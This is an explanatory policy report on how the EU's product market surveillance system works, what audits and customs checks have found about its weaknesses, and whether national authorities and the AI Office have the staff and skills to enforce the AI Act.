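# EU product market surveillance: its track record and its capacity to enforce the AI Act

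## How EU product surveillance works and how the AI Act uses it

In market surveillance, public authorities check products that are on sale in the European Union or entering it, and can order businesses to correct, withdraw or recall them. It covers toys, chargers, machinery and many other non-food goods. Each member state appoints its own authorities. The AI Act, the law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024, treats AI systems as a kind of product and leaves much of the checking to market surveillance authorities, rather than creating a separate inspectorate to cover every AI system.

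The general law on such checks is the European Union's Market Surveillance Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which has applied in full since July 2021. It works alongside an older template for product laws, the New Legislative Framework. Ashton's *European product act*, a 2026 briefing for members of the European Parliament, traces the template to two acts of 2008. One contains model provisions for product laws, so that the rules for toys and radio equipment, for example, share definitions and procedures. The other governs accreditation, the public control of the bodies that assess products. It also contained the rules on market surveillance until the 2019 regulation took them over.

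### A charger from outside the EU

EU law sets essential requirements for products and leaves the detail to technical standards. A phone charger made in China and sold in the EU, for example, must not electrocute anyone, start a fire or disturb other electronics. If the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request and referenced in the EU's Official Journal, the charger is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

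The next step is conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the product meets the requirements. For a charger, the manufacturer does this alone by running the tests, compiling a technical file, signing a declaration of conformity and affixing the CE marking. For some riskier products, including many medical devices, the manufacturer must also involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess such products. The CE marking is the manufacturer's own statement, though shoppers easily mistake it for an official stamp. No public authority has seen the charger at this point. Cars and medicines need approval before sale, but most products do not, so the system depends on what authorities do later.

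The first public check may come at the border. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, customs officers, or another authority chosen by the member state, select consignments by risk analysis. They must suspend a consignment if its papers are missing or doubtful, if the CE marking is false or misleading, if the required name and address of a responsible business in the EU is absent, or if they have any other cause to suspect the product. They then notify the market surveillance authority, which has four working days to ask that the suspension continue. If it does not reply, the consignment is released, provided that the other import formalities are in order. Goods can therefore enter because the authority found nothing wrong or because it was too busy to answer, though release is not proof of conformity.

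Once the charger is on sale, the authority can check it in a shop or on a website. An online offer counts as making a product available if the seller targets buyers in the EU, so inspectors can act before anyone buys it. They usually check documents first, then examine the product or test it in a laboratory where appropriate. They decide what to check based on risk, including known hazards, complaints and the business's record. Article 14 of the regulation guarantees them a minimum set of powers. They can demand documents and access to embedded software, inspect premises unannounced, buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. They can also require the removal of an online listing if nothing else will end a serious risk.

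Suppose the laboratory finds that the charger's insulation fails. The authority normally gives the business at least ten working days to respond, then requires corrective action by a deadline. That can mean repairing the fault, warning users, withdrawing the charger (stopping it in the supply chain) or recalling it (getting it back from buyers). If the business does nothing, the authority must have the charger withdrawn or recalled, or restrict its sale, and must inform the Commission and the other member states. Authorities in those states must then presume that the charger breaks the rules, unless they investigate and conclude that it complies.

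### National authorities, the Commission and two databases

Member states hold nearly all the coercive power in this chain. Each decides how many authorities to have and how to divide the products among them, and must give them enough money, staff and expertise. An authority that cannot obtain information held in another member state may request it from its counterpart there, which has 30 days to supply it. The first authority may also ask the counterpart to take enforcement measures. The counterpart can decline if the work would substantially impair its own activities.

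Under this regulation, the Commission mostly coordinates and is not responsible for ordering non-compliant products off the market. It runs the secretariat of the Union Product Compliance Network. The network brings national authorities together, and its decisions are non-binding recommendations. The Commission also organises joint testing projects and can designate laboratories to serve authorities across the EU.

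The Commission also maintains two information systems. Safety Gate, which the regulation still calls by its old name, RAPEX, is for alerts. An authority that acts against a product posing a serious risk must immediately notify the Commission through this system if the problem extends beyond its own country. According to Ashton, authorities reported 4,671 dangerous non-food products in 2025, but this number rises with inspectors' effort as well as with the number of dangerous products. ICSMS, the shared case database, is broader and less well known. Authorities use it to record the results of in-depth checks, including test reports and corrective action, and to ask each other for help. An inspector in Lisbon can see that a colleague in Helsinki has already tested a charger, if the colleague entered the result.

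### The responsible person

An authority that orders a product corrected or recalled needs somebody to send the order to. In ordinary import trade that is the importer, a company inside the EU with premises and assets. But when a customer in Ghent buys a charger directly from a seller in Shenzhen, there may be no importer, and a Belgian authority has little power over a business in China. Ashton notes that e-commerce was already a concern in the recitals of the 2019 regulation. The volume has grown since then, and 4.6 billion low-value consignments entered the EU in 2024.

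Article 4 of the Market Surveillance Regulation addresses this gap. Products covered by the laws on its list may go on the market only if a business based in the EU is responsible for them. This can be the manufacturer, the importer or an authorised representative with a written mandate from the manufacturer. If there is none of these, the responsible business is the fulfilment service provider, a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch for the seller. Postal and parcel companies do not count. A seller who posts chargers directly from the factory therefore has no fulfilment service provider to rely on and must appoint a representative.

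Article 4 gives the responsible person modest duties, which do not include testing the product. The responsible person must verify that the declaration of conformity and the technical file exist, give authorities documents on request, report risks and cooperate in corrective action. The person's name and postal address must appear on the product, its packaging, the parcel or an accompanying document, where customs can check for them.

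### A CV-screening tool from outside the EU

Instead of a charger, the product could be a program that ranks job applicants, which an American company sells to European employers over the internet. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. Such a system must meet requirements for risk management, training data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

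The tool's route to market starts much as the charger's did. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, the company that develops the tool, which the Act calls the provider, assesses it by internal control, without a notified body. The same applies to every category of stand-alone high-risk system except biometrics. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, sets out the steps. The provider verifies its own quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that the design and development process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE marking.

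Customs controls apply to goods declared for import, so they do not cover a tool that an employer uses by logging in to a website. Any checks by a public authority will come after the tool is in use.

The AI Act has its own rule for making someone in the EU answerable for a high-risk system. *Article 22* requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative, by written mandate, before making such a system available (European Commission). This ensures that a person in the EU can "under all circumstances" give authorities all the necessary information on the system's compliance (*Recital 82*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The representative must keep the technical documentation available for ten years (AI Act text quoted by Blue Note Logic). A provider that appoints nobody risks a ban on the system and a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Friedl 2025,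 for the law firm Taylor Wessing), and the representative can be fined too.

Article 4 of the Market Surveillance Regulation appears not to apply to stand-alone AI systems. It covers only products under a closed list of laws, and the AI Act is not on that list. Article 74 of the AI Act, discussed below, extends the regulation to AI systems in general terms, but reading "product" as "AI system" does not add a law to the list. Article 4 still applies to a listed product that contains an AI system, such as a toy with a built-in chatbot.

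Article 22 has no counterpart to the fulfilment provider, which becomes responsible when nobody else is. It also covers only high-risk systems, so a foreign provider of an ordinary chatbot needs no representative under it. But an AI system in use has a deployer, in this case the employer. Unlike the buyer of a charger, a European employer can be investigated by the authorities, because the AI Act counts deployers among the operators they can investigate.

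### Inspection and orders under the AI Act

*Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, applies the Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems by treating them as products, and gives authorities further powers suited to software. Providers must give authorities full access to documentation and to the data sets used for training, validation and testing, remotely where appropriate. Authorities can get source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to assess conformity, and have already exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. An authority that lacks the skill to do that testing will find it hard to show that the testing was insufficient.

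Suppose that rejected applicants complain and the authority suspects that the tool marks down women. *Article 79*, as published by the European Commission, sets out the procedure. It covers risks to fundamental rights, which are new to inspectors of products such as chargers. If the authority has sufficient reason to believe the tool poses such a risk, it must evaluate the tool against all the Act's requirements and cooperate with the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. If the tool fails, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the problem extends beyond one country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states, and the operator must fix the tool everywhere in the EU.

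If the operator does not comply, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the tool on its national market and notifies the other national authorities. If nobody objects within three months, or within 30 days for practices the Act prohibits outright, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take restrictive measures too. If another authority objects in time, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure*, as reproduced by Springlex, requires the Commission to consult the authority and the operator and evaluate the measure. *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*, also reproduced by Springlex, allows an authority to demand action against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

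### National authorities and the AI Office

The authority in this story need not be national. A 2026 amending law, the AI omnibus, or in full the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), widened the role of the AI Office, the Commission department responsible for enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI models. Together with Article 74 it produces this division:

| AI system | Supervisor |
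|---|---|
| High-risk system in a regulated product, such as a toy or a medical device | The authority for that product, unless the member state designates another |
| Most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as a CV-screening tool | The national authority that the member state designates |
| High-risk system that a bank or insurer uses in its financial services | The national financial supervisor, unless the member state picks another authority |
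| High-risk system for law enforcement, border management, justice or elections | The data protection authority or a similarly independent body |
| System built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group | The AI Office, with exceptions |
| System that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |
| System that an EU institution uses | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

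Under the exceptions in the fifth row, national authorities supervise AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, along with certain systems of police forces, border agencies, financial institutions and courts. The exceptions do not cover recruitment, so the CV tool's supervisor depends on whether the same company developed both the tool and its underlying model. If a start-up builds the tool on a model it licenses from another company, a national authority supervises the start-up. If the model's developer sells its own CV tool built on the same model, the AI Office supervises the developer, while national authorities supervise the employer who uses the tool.

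The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. The AI omnibus specifies several of these powers: inspections, binding commitments, fines, and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Office relies on national authorities to help with inspections on their territory. National authorities can refer suspected infringements to the Office, which must tell them within four months whether it will act.

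Under the omnibus, most of the AI Act does not apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The timetable

The Article 79 procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but the requirements it would enforce against a CV-screening tool have not yet taken effect. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that enforcement began that day for prohibited practices and general-purpose models, and that new transparency duties for chatbots and AI-made content took effect. Under the AI omnibus, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Article 22 applies from the same dates, so the American company needs no representative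 for its CV tool until December 2027. According to the recitals, the delay is partly due to missing standards and partly to member states that were late in setting up their authorities.

Even then, the rules will not cover every tool in use. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The company that sells its first licence in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers after that date. An inspector who investigates the tool in 2028 will have to establish when it first reached the market and whether any later update significantly changed its design before assessing whether it treats applicants fairly.

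## What evaluations, audits and inspections have found

National authorities have enforced the Market Surveillance Regulation since July 2021. Several EU bodies have since assessed the system and mostly found that it works poorly, especially for goods that sellers outside the EU ship directly to buyers. It is harder to say how poorly, because none of the checks behind these findings used a random sample of the whole market.

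### Evaluations of the regulation

The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2025) is the closest thing to an official evaluation of the 2019 rules, though it concentrates on a single article. According to the report, the Commission's 2017 proposal sought to make someone in the EU responsible for nearly every product under harmonised rules, but Parliament and the Council limited Article 4 to products under 18 laws. They based the choice on the risks, the number of known breaches and how much each sector traded through physical supply chains.

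The report rests mainly on a study by the consultancy Deloitte, and most of the figures date from 2022. Deloitte surveyed the EU's roughly 1,000 market surveillance authorities and received 118 replies, including 25 from Germany and one each from France, Poland, Belgium and Malta. Of the 118, 108 had checked a product covered by Article 4. Deloitte also heard from 60 manufacturers (50 of them through the polling firm Ipsos, in Germany and France), two importers, one fulfilment company and no authorised representatives. The survey therefore offers little evidence on how well authorised representatives perform, although the AI Act relies on them to reach foreign providers of high-risk systems.

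Half of the 108 authorities had noticed no change in safety or compliance from Article 4, and another 37% had no opinion. In 2022 the authorities found 12% of the covered products they checked to be non-compliant, the same share as in 2019, two years before the article applied. This is weak evidence that the article failed, because it was barely a year old and because the non-compliance rate can stay steady in an improving market if inspectors get better at picking suspect products. Most authorities (72%) said that responsible persons replied always or in most cases when contacted about a suspect product.

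How often inspectors find a responsible person depends on where they look. In 7% of the 29,745 Article 4 checks that the surveyed authorities reported for 2022, the product carried no responsible person's name, and in another 5% the business named was unreachable or denied responsibility. In a more demanding test in the second half of 2023, authorities from 11 countries picked 215 online offers from sellers outside the EU and asked who the responsible person was. They got a name in 43% of cases. They then wrote to the businesses named, and only 34% of these requests led to a confirmation. The authorities could therefore count only 31 offers, or 14%, as compliant.

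This test was strict because it counted silence as failure, and a seller who ignores a foreign inspector's letter may still print a valid name on the box. But an authority that wants a dangerous charger recalled also needs a reply, and in most of these cases it would not have received one.

Customs could do little to help because import declarations did not include the responsible person's name, so officers had to open the parcel to find it. The Commission concluded that this "basically prevents any effective enforcement at EU external borders". Ministers have since approved a customs reform that treats non-EU platforms as the importers of what they sell to EU customers, according to *EU targets non-EU platforms with strict customs reforms and penalties overhaul* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

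In *The 2026 Annual Single Market and Competitiveness Report*, the European Commission called the overall performance of EU market surveillance "still insufficient", citing the low number of checks, uneven national performance and inefficient cooperation between authorities. This judgement takes up one paragraph of the report and does not come from a dedicated inquiry. The Commission was also preparing to propose a reform, so it had a reason to stress the faults.

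The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other civil society groups, evaluated the regulation in April 2026. According to Ashton's summary, it found overall that the problems lie in enforcement, not in the rules. Antje Gerstein, who led the work, wrote in the committee's *Closing the gap between rules and reality* that the legal foundation is robust, but that authorities struggle to identify who is responsible for small consignments and that banned products return to marketplaces under new listings. Yet the committee also wants new rules, including duties for large online intermediaries, binding terms for cooperation between customs and market surveillance authorities, and minimum quality criteria for authorised representatives. These would be unnecessary if enforcing the existing law were enough. The committee's evidence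 better supports a narrower claim that the product requirements are sound but the rules for reaching foreign sellers are inadequate.

The regulation requires a full evaluation by 31 December 2026. The Commission scheduled it for the last quarter of the year, after its planned date for proposing the reform. Ashton noted in June that the reform was being drafted without an evaluation of the current law to support it. The reform was still a draft on 10 September, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026).

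### The Court of Auditors

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, is more independent of the policy than the Commission, but its audits have only touched on product market surveillance. Its 2019 report on e-commerce dealt with VAT and customs duties. According to EUbusiness' *E-commerce still vulnerable to VAT and customs duty evasion* (2019), the auditors found that national tax authorities' checks on cross-border online sales were weak, and that countries exchanged too little information with each other and with non-EU countries. They also found that the EU could not prevent sellers from understating the value of goods to stay below the tax and duty thresholds. Product inspectors deal with the same distant sellers, so they may have similar problems, but evading tax or duty on a product does not make it unsafe.

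Two later reports are also limited in scope. Special report 01/2020 covers ecodesign and energy labelling, which concern only energy-related products. Special report 04/2021 covers customs controls as they relate to the EU's financial interests.

The European Court of Auditors' *2026+ Work Programme* includes no audit of product surveillance as a whole. It lists 73 special reports and reviews for 2026 and 2027, including audits of the illegal tobacco trade and of the IT systems that member states use to manage customs duties. Unless the Court changes its plans, the AI Act's high-risk rules will start to apply in December 2027 without such an audit of the system that will enforce them.

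### Sweeps of online marketplaces

In April and May 2025, national authorities carried out the first EU product safety sweep, on childcare articles. They checked listings for the information that the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to consumer products since December 2024, requires sellers to display. They did not do laboratory tests. The Consumer Safety Network's *Summary results of the first product safety sweep* gives the detailed results, and The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports on the second sweep.

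| | 2025 sweep | 2026 sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Childcare articles | Childcare and gym products |
| Listings checked | 1,741 | Nearly 1,700 |
| Marketplaces covered | 47 | 35 |
| Marketplaces registered with Safety Gate | 53% | 91% |
| Listings with full manufacturer, responsible-person and product details | At most 52% | 58% |
| Orders sent to marketplaces | 252 | 560 |

The authorities did not publish a combined figure for 2025, but it cannot exceed 52%, the share of listings with full manufacturer details. The 2026 figure is therefore at least six percentage points higher. The two samples are not fully comparable, because the 2026 sweep added gym products and covered 12 fewer marketplaces. Smaller platforms had performed much worse than the largest in 2025, so if the authorities dropped mainly small platforms, the average would have risen without any seller doing better.

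In 2025, 68% of listings gave full details of a responsible person in the EU. The share was 81% on the five largest platforms and 38% on the others. But some authorities found that the business named did not exist or did not know that a seller had named it. The share of listings with a genuine responsible person was therefore below 68%, and possibly far below, judging by the 2023 exercise in which inspectors wrote to the businesses named.

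Sixteen of the 2025 offers were for products that authorities had already reported as dangerous in Safety Gate. Inspectors saw ten listings reappear after marketplaces had removed them. Ireland's Competition and Consumer Protection Commission alone issued 72 of the 252 orders, according to its *EU and Irish consumer authorities order the removal* (2025). That may reflect unusually active enforcement, or it may be because Shein and Temu run their EU business from Dublin.

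### Checks on parcels from outside the EU

From April to June 2025, customs and market surveillance authorities examined 20,000 toys and small electronic devices that sellers outside the EU had sent directly to buyers. They concentrated on Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon, which account for more than 90% of small parcels, according to Agence Europe's *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages*. Ashton reports that 55% of the items examined broke the rules. The European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026) reports that laboratories then tested a selection of the items and found 84% of those tested to be dangerous.

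A second round, from October to December, covered 11,338 items. EU Reporter's *Protein powder, sunglasses, moisturiser* gives failure rates of 65% for cosmetics and 60% for protective equipment such as bicycle helmets. Items failed for a missing label or document as well as for a forbidden ingredient, so these rates do not show how many items could hurt anyone.

The checks also do not show what share of all parcels breaks the rules, because the Commission had announced them for imports with a particular risk of non-compliance. Suppose that 1,000 parcels arrive, inspectors open the 200 that look most suspicious, and 110 fail. The inspectors would report a failure rate of 55%, but the rate for all 1,000 would be 15% if 5% of the other 800 also break the rules, and 51% if half of them do. An earlier joint project, part of the Coordinated Activities for the Safety of Products (CASP), has the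 same limitation. It tested 92 toys from non-EU sellers, which the authorities had prioritised, and 84% failed.

The 2025 results are still informative because the authorities that Deloitte surveyed found fault in only about 9% of their checks in 2022. Inspectors also choose their targets in ordinary checks, so the wide gap between the two results suggests that goods posted from abroad are considerably worse than those that authorities usually see.

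### How many products the authorities check

The Commission's 2026 annual report gives a figure of 102 checks per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 in 2023. The Commission puts the single market at 450 million consumers, in a strategy that EU Monitor reproduces. That makes:

102 × 450 = 45,900 checks in a year

In the same year, 4.6 billion small parcels arrived, or about 100,000 for every check.

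The total is only an illustration. The 102 is a median of national rates, so Malta counts as much as Germany, and the true total is lower if the large countries fall below the median. The figure also covers only investigations that authorities record in ICSMS, their shared case database. The text of the Commission's report loosely calls these investigations parcels. Many checks probably never reach the database, since about a tenth of the authorities reported nearly 30,000 Article 4 checks to Deloitte for 2022 alone. Part of the rise from 82 to 102 may therefore be due to better record-keeping.

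Customs authorities use a different denominator, the number of items imported. The figures for 2022 and 2024 come from The Brussels Times' *Only 82 per million products entering EU are checked for compliance* (2025), and the 2024 import total comes from The European Conservative's *Brussels Admits Major Failures in EU Import Controls*. The figures for 2025 come from Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs*, which covers the Commission's July 2026 report.

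| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs checks on product compliance | 305,143 | 392,529 | 387,588 |
| Items imported | 1.5 billion | 4.8 billion | Nearly 6 billion |
| Checks per million items | 203 | 82 | 65 |
| Items refused entry | 29,798 | 64,322 | 58,391 |
| Refusals per million items | 20 | 13 | 9.7 |

Between 2022 and 2024, customs officers carried out 29% more checks, but imports more than tripled, so the rate of checks fell by 60%. In 2025, the number of checks barely changed while imports grew by another quarter. If imports had stayed at 1.5 billion, the 2025 checks would have amounted to about 258 per million, well above the 2022 rate.

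A fall in imports can also make the authorities' record look better than it is. The number of small parcels rose from 1.4 billion in 2022 to 5.8 billion in 2025, but Euronews' *EU halves cheap parcel influx in bid to rein in Chinese e-commerce* (2026) reported in September that the inflow had halved, after the EU introduced a €3 duty on such goods on 1 July. If the drop lasts, the check rate will nearly double even if the number of inspections stays the same.

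Refusals rose from about 10% of checks in 2022 to 16% in 2024. Either better targeting or worse goods could explain the rise. The European Commission's *Stronger customs controls and cooperation* (2025) acknowledges that controls need to be better as well as more numerous.

Customs misses the most non-compliant products in small parcels. These parcels made up 88.9% of imported products in 2024, but officers found only 1.2 non-compliant parcels per million, according to Agence Europe's *European customs overwhelmed by unprecedented influx of small non-compliant parcels*. There is no market-wide failure rate, but even if only 1% of parcels broke the rules, a far lower rate than any the targeted checks found, customs would have caught about one in 8,000 of them.

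The Commission's July 2026 report shows that very large national differences persist, according to Pandiello's *EU customs controls fail to keep pace with e-commerce surge, report shows* (2026). In 2024 the most effective country stopped 175 products per million and the least effective stopped 0.1. The Commission refused to name the least effective country for fear that dishonest traders would redirect their goods there. Austria stopped unsafe goods at about 20 times the EU average in 2025, according to Heute's *"Positives Beispiel": Österreichs Zoll greift durch* (2026). Geography may explain some of the gap, since a country with a big parcel hub has far more imports, which lowers its rate. But goods cleared in one member state can circulate in all of them, so weak controls in one country expose buyers elsewhere.

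### Record numbers of alerts

Safety Gate recorded 4,671 alerts in 2025, the most since the system began in 2003 and more than double the number in 2022. National authorities also reported 5,794 follow-up actions, 35% more than the year before. *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026) presents these increases as a sign of growing effectiveness. But in comments quoted by Euronews (2026), Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that dangerous toys, cosmetics and chargers keep arriving, often through Chinese marketplaces, and that in practice nobody in the supply chain is held responsible for them.

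The number of alerts is consistent with both readings, since it depends on inspectors' effort as well as on how safe the goods are. Changes in the law also raise it. Authorities first reported nail polish containing the chemical TPO in 2025, the year the EU banned it. Cosmetics accounted for 36% of all alerts, and almost eight in ten of those concerned one banned fragrance, BMCHA, which was therefore the subject of more than a quarter of the year's alerts.

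The figures on country of origin need the same caution. China was the source of 2,006 of the products, but 1,648 came from the European Economic Area itself. Nobody can tell from these numbers which country's or region's products are more likely to be dangerous without knowing how many of each the authorities examined.

A Safety Gate alert does not reliably stop sales of a product either. In 2025 a Commission web crawler scanned 1.6 million websites for products already listed in Safety Gate and found more than 20,800 of those products for sale.

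## Staff, money and AI expertise in the national authorities

Authorities may check so few products because they have too few inspectors, or because they use their inspectors badly. Telling these explanations apart would require comparable figures on what the authorities spend and do, and these do not exist. D'Angelo, Casolari and colleagues (2026) looked for such figures for the European Parliament in *Mapping the funding gaps in the market surveillance and customs enforcement*. They emailed requests for information to authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, which have 178 market surveillance authorities between them, but only a small minority replied. Their account of market surveillance budgets draws on Dutch, Polish and Spanish authorities, with nothing comparable from France or Italy, and the sample did not include Germany.

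### How product authorities get their money

Respondents agree that an authority generally gets about the same budget as the year before, plus something extra if it has taken on a new task. D'Angelo and colleagues found no sign that any country systematically works out how many inspections it needs and how many staff those would require. Most of the money goes on salaries and running costs, which are hard to change quickly. An authority whose workload doubles because of online shopping therefore doesn't automatically get more staff.

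Spain's authority for telecommunications equipment, one of the few with a published funding figure, gets €524,000 a year, mainly for outside laboratories and technical assistance, and finds the amount difficult to change. In Poland, the transport equipment inspectorate is funded by fees for its services, while the consumer protection office and the labour inspectorate depend on the state budget. Fines collected by Dutch authorities and by these two state-funded Polish ones go to the treasury, so collecting more fines does not give them money for more inspectors.

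EU money changes little. The current EU budget sets aside €105 million for market surveillance over the seven years from 2021 to 2027. Spread evenly, that would be:

€105 million ÷ 7 years ÷ 27 countries = about €556,000 per country per year

This is roughly the budget of the one Spanish authority. The money pays for joint projects, databases and shared testing facilities, not for national inspectors' salaries. Customs authorities have two EU programmes of their own, worth almost €2 billion over the same period. D'Angelo and colleagues think that laboratory equipment and data tools are the quickest way to improve checks, because buying them does not require governments to restructure their workforces. But the Commission's interim evaluation of the EU programme, which they cite, found that shared facilities help only where national authorities have the staff to use them.

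The study concludes that authorities suffer from "systemic and structural under-capacity". Its main evidence is the fall in customs checks per imported item between 2022 and 2024. This shows that the workload outgrew the checks, but not how much money would close the gap or what the right number of checks is. EU law sets no minimum number of checks, so the study could not calculate a shortfall in euros or posts. It also cites a Commission finding that 74% of the consignments that customs suspended in 2024 were later released. That figure combines goods in which the market surveillance authority found no fault with goods released because it missed its deadline, and only the missed deadlines point to a lack of staff.

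The evidence on staff numbers is also stronger for customs. A French parliamentary report found that the country's customs service had lost about a quarter of its staff since the 1990s. Nobody has a comparable figure for market surveillance across the EU. Some countries stop far more bad products than others, which suggests that resources matter, but D'Angelo and colleagues note that priorities may differ too. A government that does not care much about unsafe imports could spend extra money on something else.

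### What the AI Act requires

Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. The Market Surveillance Regulation already contains a similar requirement for product authorities, with the results described above. Article 70, as adopted in 2024, is more specific about skills. Each authority must have enough permanently available staff who between them have an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. They must also know the relevant standards and laws. Member states must reassess these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities' resources are adequate.

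One person will rarely have all these skills, so even a small authority would need several specialists or a way to borrow them. But the article sets no minimum number of staff, so a government can call three people adequate and the Commission would have trouble proving otherwise.

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act reportedly estimated that each member state would need between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff. Across 27 countries, that gives a range of:

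27 × 1 = 27 posts, to 27 × 25 = 675 posts

The upper figure applies only if Malta needs as many people as Germany, so the estimate implies a total well below 675. Even 675 would be less than one extra person for each of the EU's roughly 1,000 market surveillance authorities, though many of those will never handle an AI case. The estimate also predates some of the work, because Parliament and the Council added two provisions during the negotiations. One gives anyone the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, and the other requires some deployers to assess the effects of a high-risk system on fundamental rights. From December 2027 those deployers must send their results to the authority (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), which will need staff to read them.

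### Which countries have appointed authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities, and many missed the deadline. The Commission keeps a list of single points of contact, the national bodies through which the public and other governments can reach a country's AI supervisors. By March 2026 the list had entries for eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). In the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, three of the eight entries, for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, carried a note that the national decision was not yet final.

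The list understates progress because it leaves out countries that had already passed laws, such as Finland. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the AI Act, looks at national legislation instead. On 17 June 2026 it counted nine countries that had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that designates outside assessors. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

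Germany has since given responsibility to its Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, under a law in force from 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. That would bring the count to at least ten.

A country can be among the nine without having a supervisor for every rule in force. Denmark is included because a 2025 law named its Agency for Digital Government and two other bodies, but that law probably covers only the rules that applied at the time, such as the bans on certain practices. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that when the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes took effect in August 2026, the government had still not decided who would supervise them. A bill had lapsed when the country held an election in March. Johan Busse,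 who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

Countries have also chosen very different structures:

| Country | Who supervises | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | A dedicated AI agency set up in 2023, with sectoral authorities | Agency exists; implementing law still a draft in June |
| Germany | Mainly the Federal Network Agency | Law in force since 29 July |
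| Netherlands | Ten sectoral authorities, coordinated by the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate | Draft law published in April |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies, with a national AI office to coordinate them | Bodies designated in 2025; office due by August |

Each structure has a drawback. If Ireland hired 25 people, the top of the Commission's reported range, and divided them equally, its 15 bodies would get fewer than two each. No body could cover the skills listed in Article 70 with so few people, so the Irish model depends on a strong central office or on staff who already have the skills. Germany can put its specialists in one place, but they will know less about hospitals or banks than a sectoral supervisor does. The TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, welcomed the single supervisor in its statement *KI-MIG* and called for it to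 build up capacity quickly.

A law can also appoint an existing regulator without giving it any new posts. National officials described limited capacity and mismatched structures as obstacles to consistent enforcement and saw no quick solution, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*.

### The AI Office

More is known about staffing at the AI Office in Brussels. In early 2025 it had around 85 people, about 30 of them working specifically on implementing the AI Act, according to Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who was arguing for a larger office. By June 2026 it had more than 140. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, according to a Commission reply to another member reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work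 on AI safety*.

In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure of 36 people for the unit that evaluates advanced models. The figures may differ because of vacancies or because they cover different kinds of contract. Either way, the unit is small for its job of checking how the developers of the most advanced models handle dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

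Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes a second enforcement unit, for regulation and compliance, and gives a total of 71 people for the two units. If 36 of them evaluate models, about 35 do the other work. The Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027.

These people will not take much work off the national authorities, which remain responsible for most stand-alone high-risk systems. A national authority can ask for help from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, but the panel cannot take over the authority's cases.

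### Are product inspectors suited to AI?

Inspectors of toys and machinery will mostly deal with AI inside the products they already check. Other bodies will supervise most stand-alone AI systems, though they too are called "market surveillance authorities". In the Future of Life Institute's survey, ten countries have chosen or are expected to choose a communications regulator to lead or coordinate supervision. Italy has chosen its cybersecurity agency, and Luxembourg proposes its data protection authority. Only France and Latvia plan to give the coordinating role to a consumer protection body of the kind that handles dangerous products.

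Still, all these bodies will be using methods designed for products, and the CV-screening tool described earlier shows where those methods fit badly. To test a charger, a laboratory takes a sample and follows a standard to check whether the insulation holds. Another laboratory should get the same result, which will normally apply to every charger of that model. The CV tool may behave differently after an update or when a different employer sets the criteria. The standards that would specify what inspectors should measure are also late.

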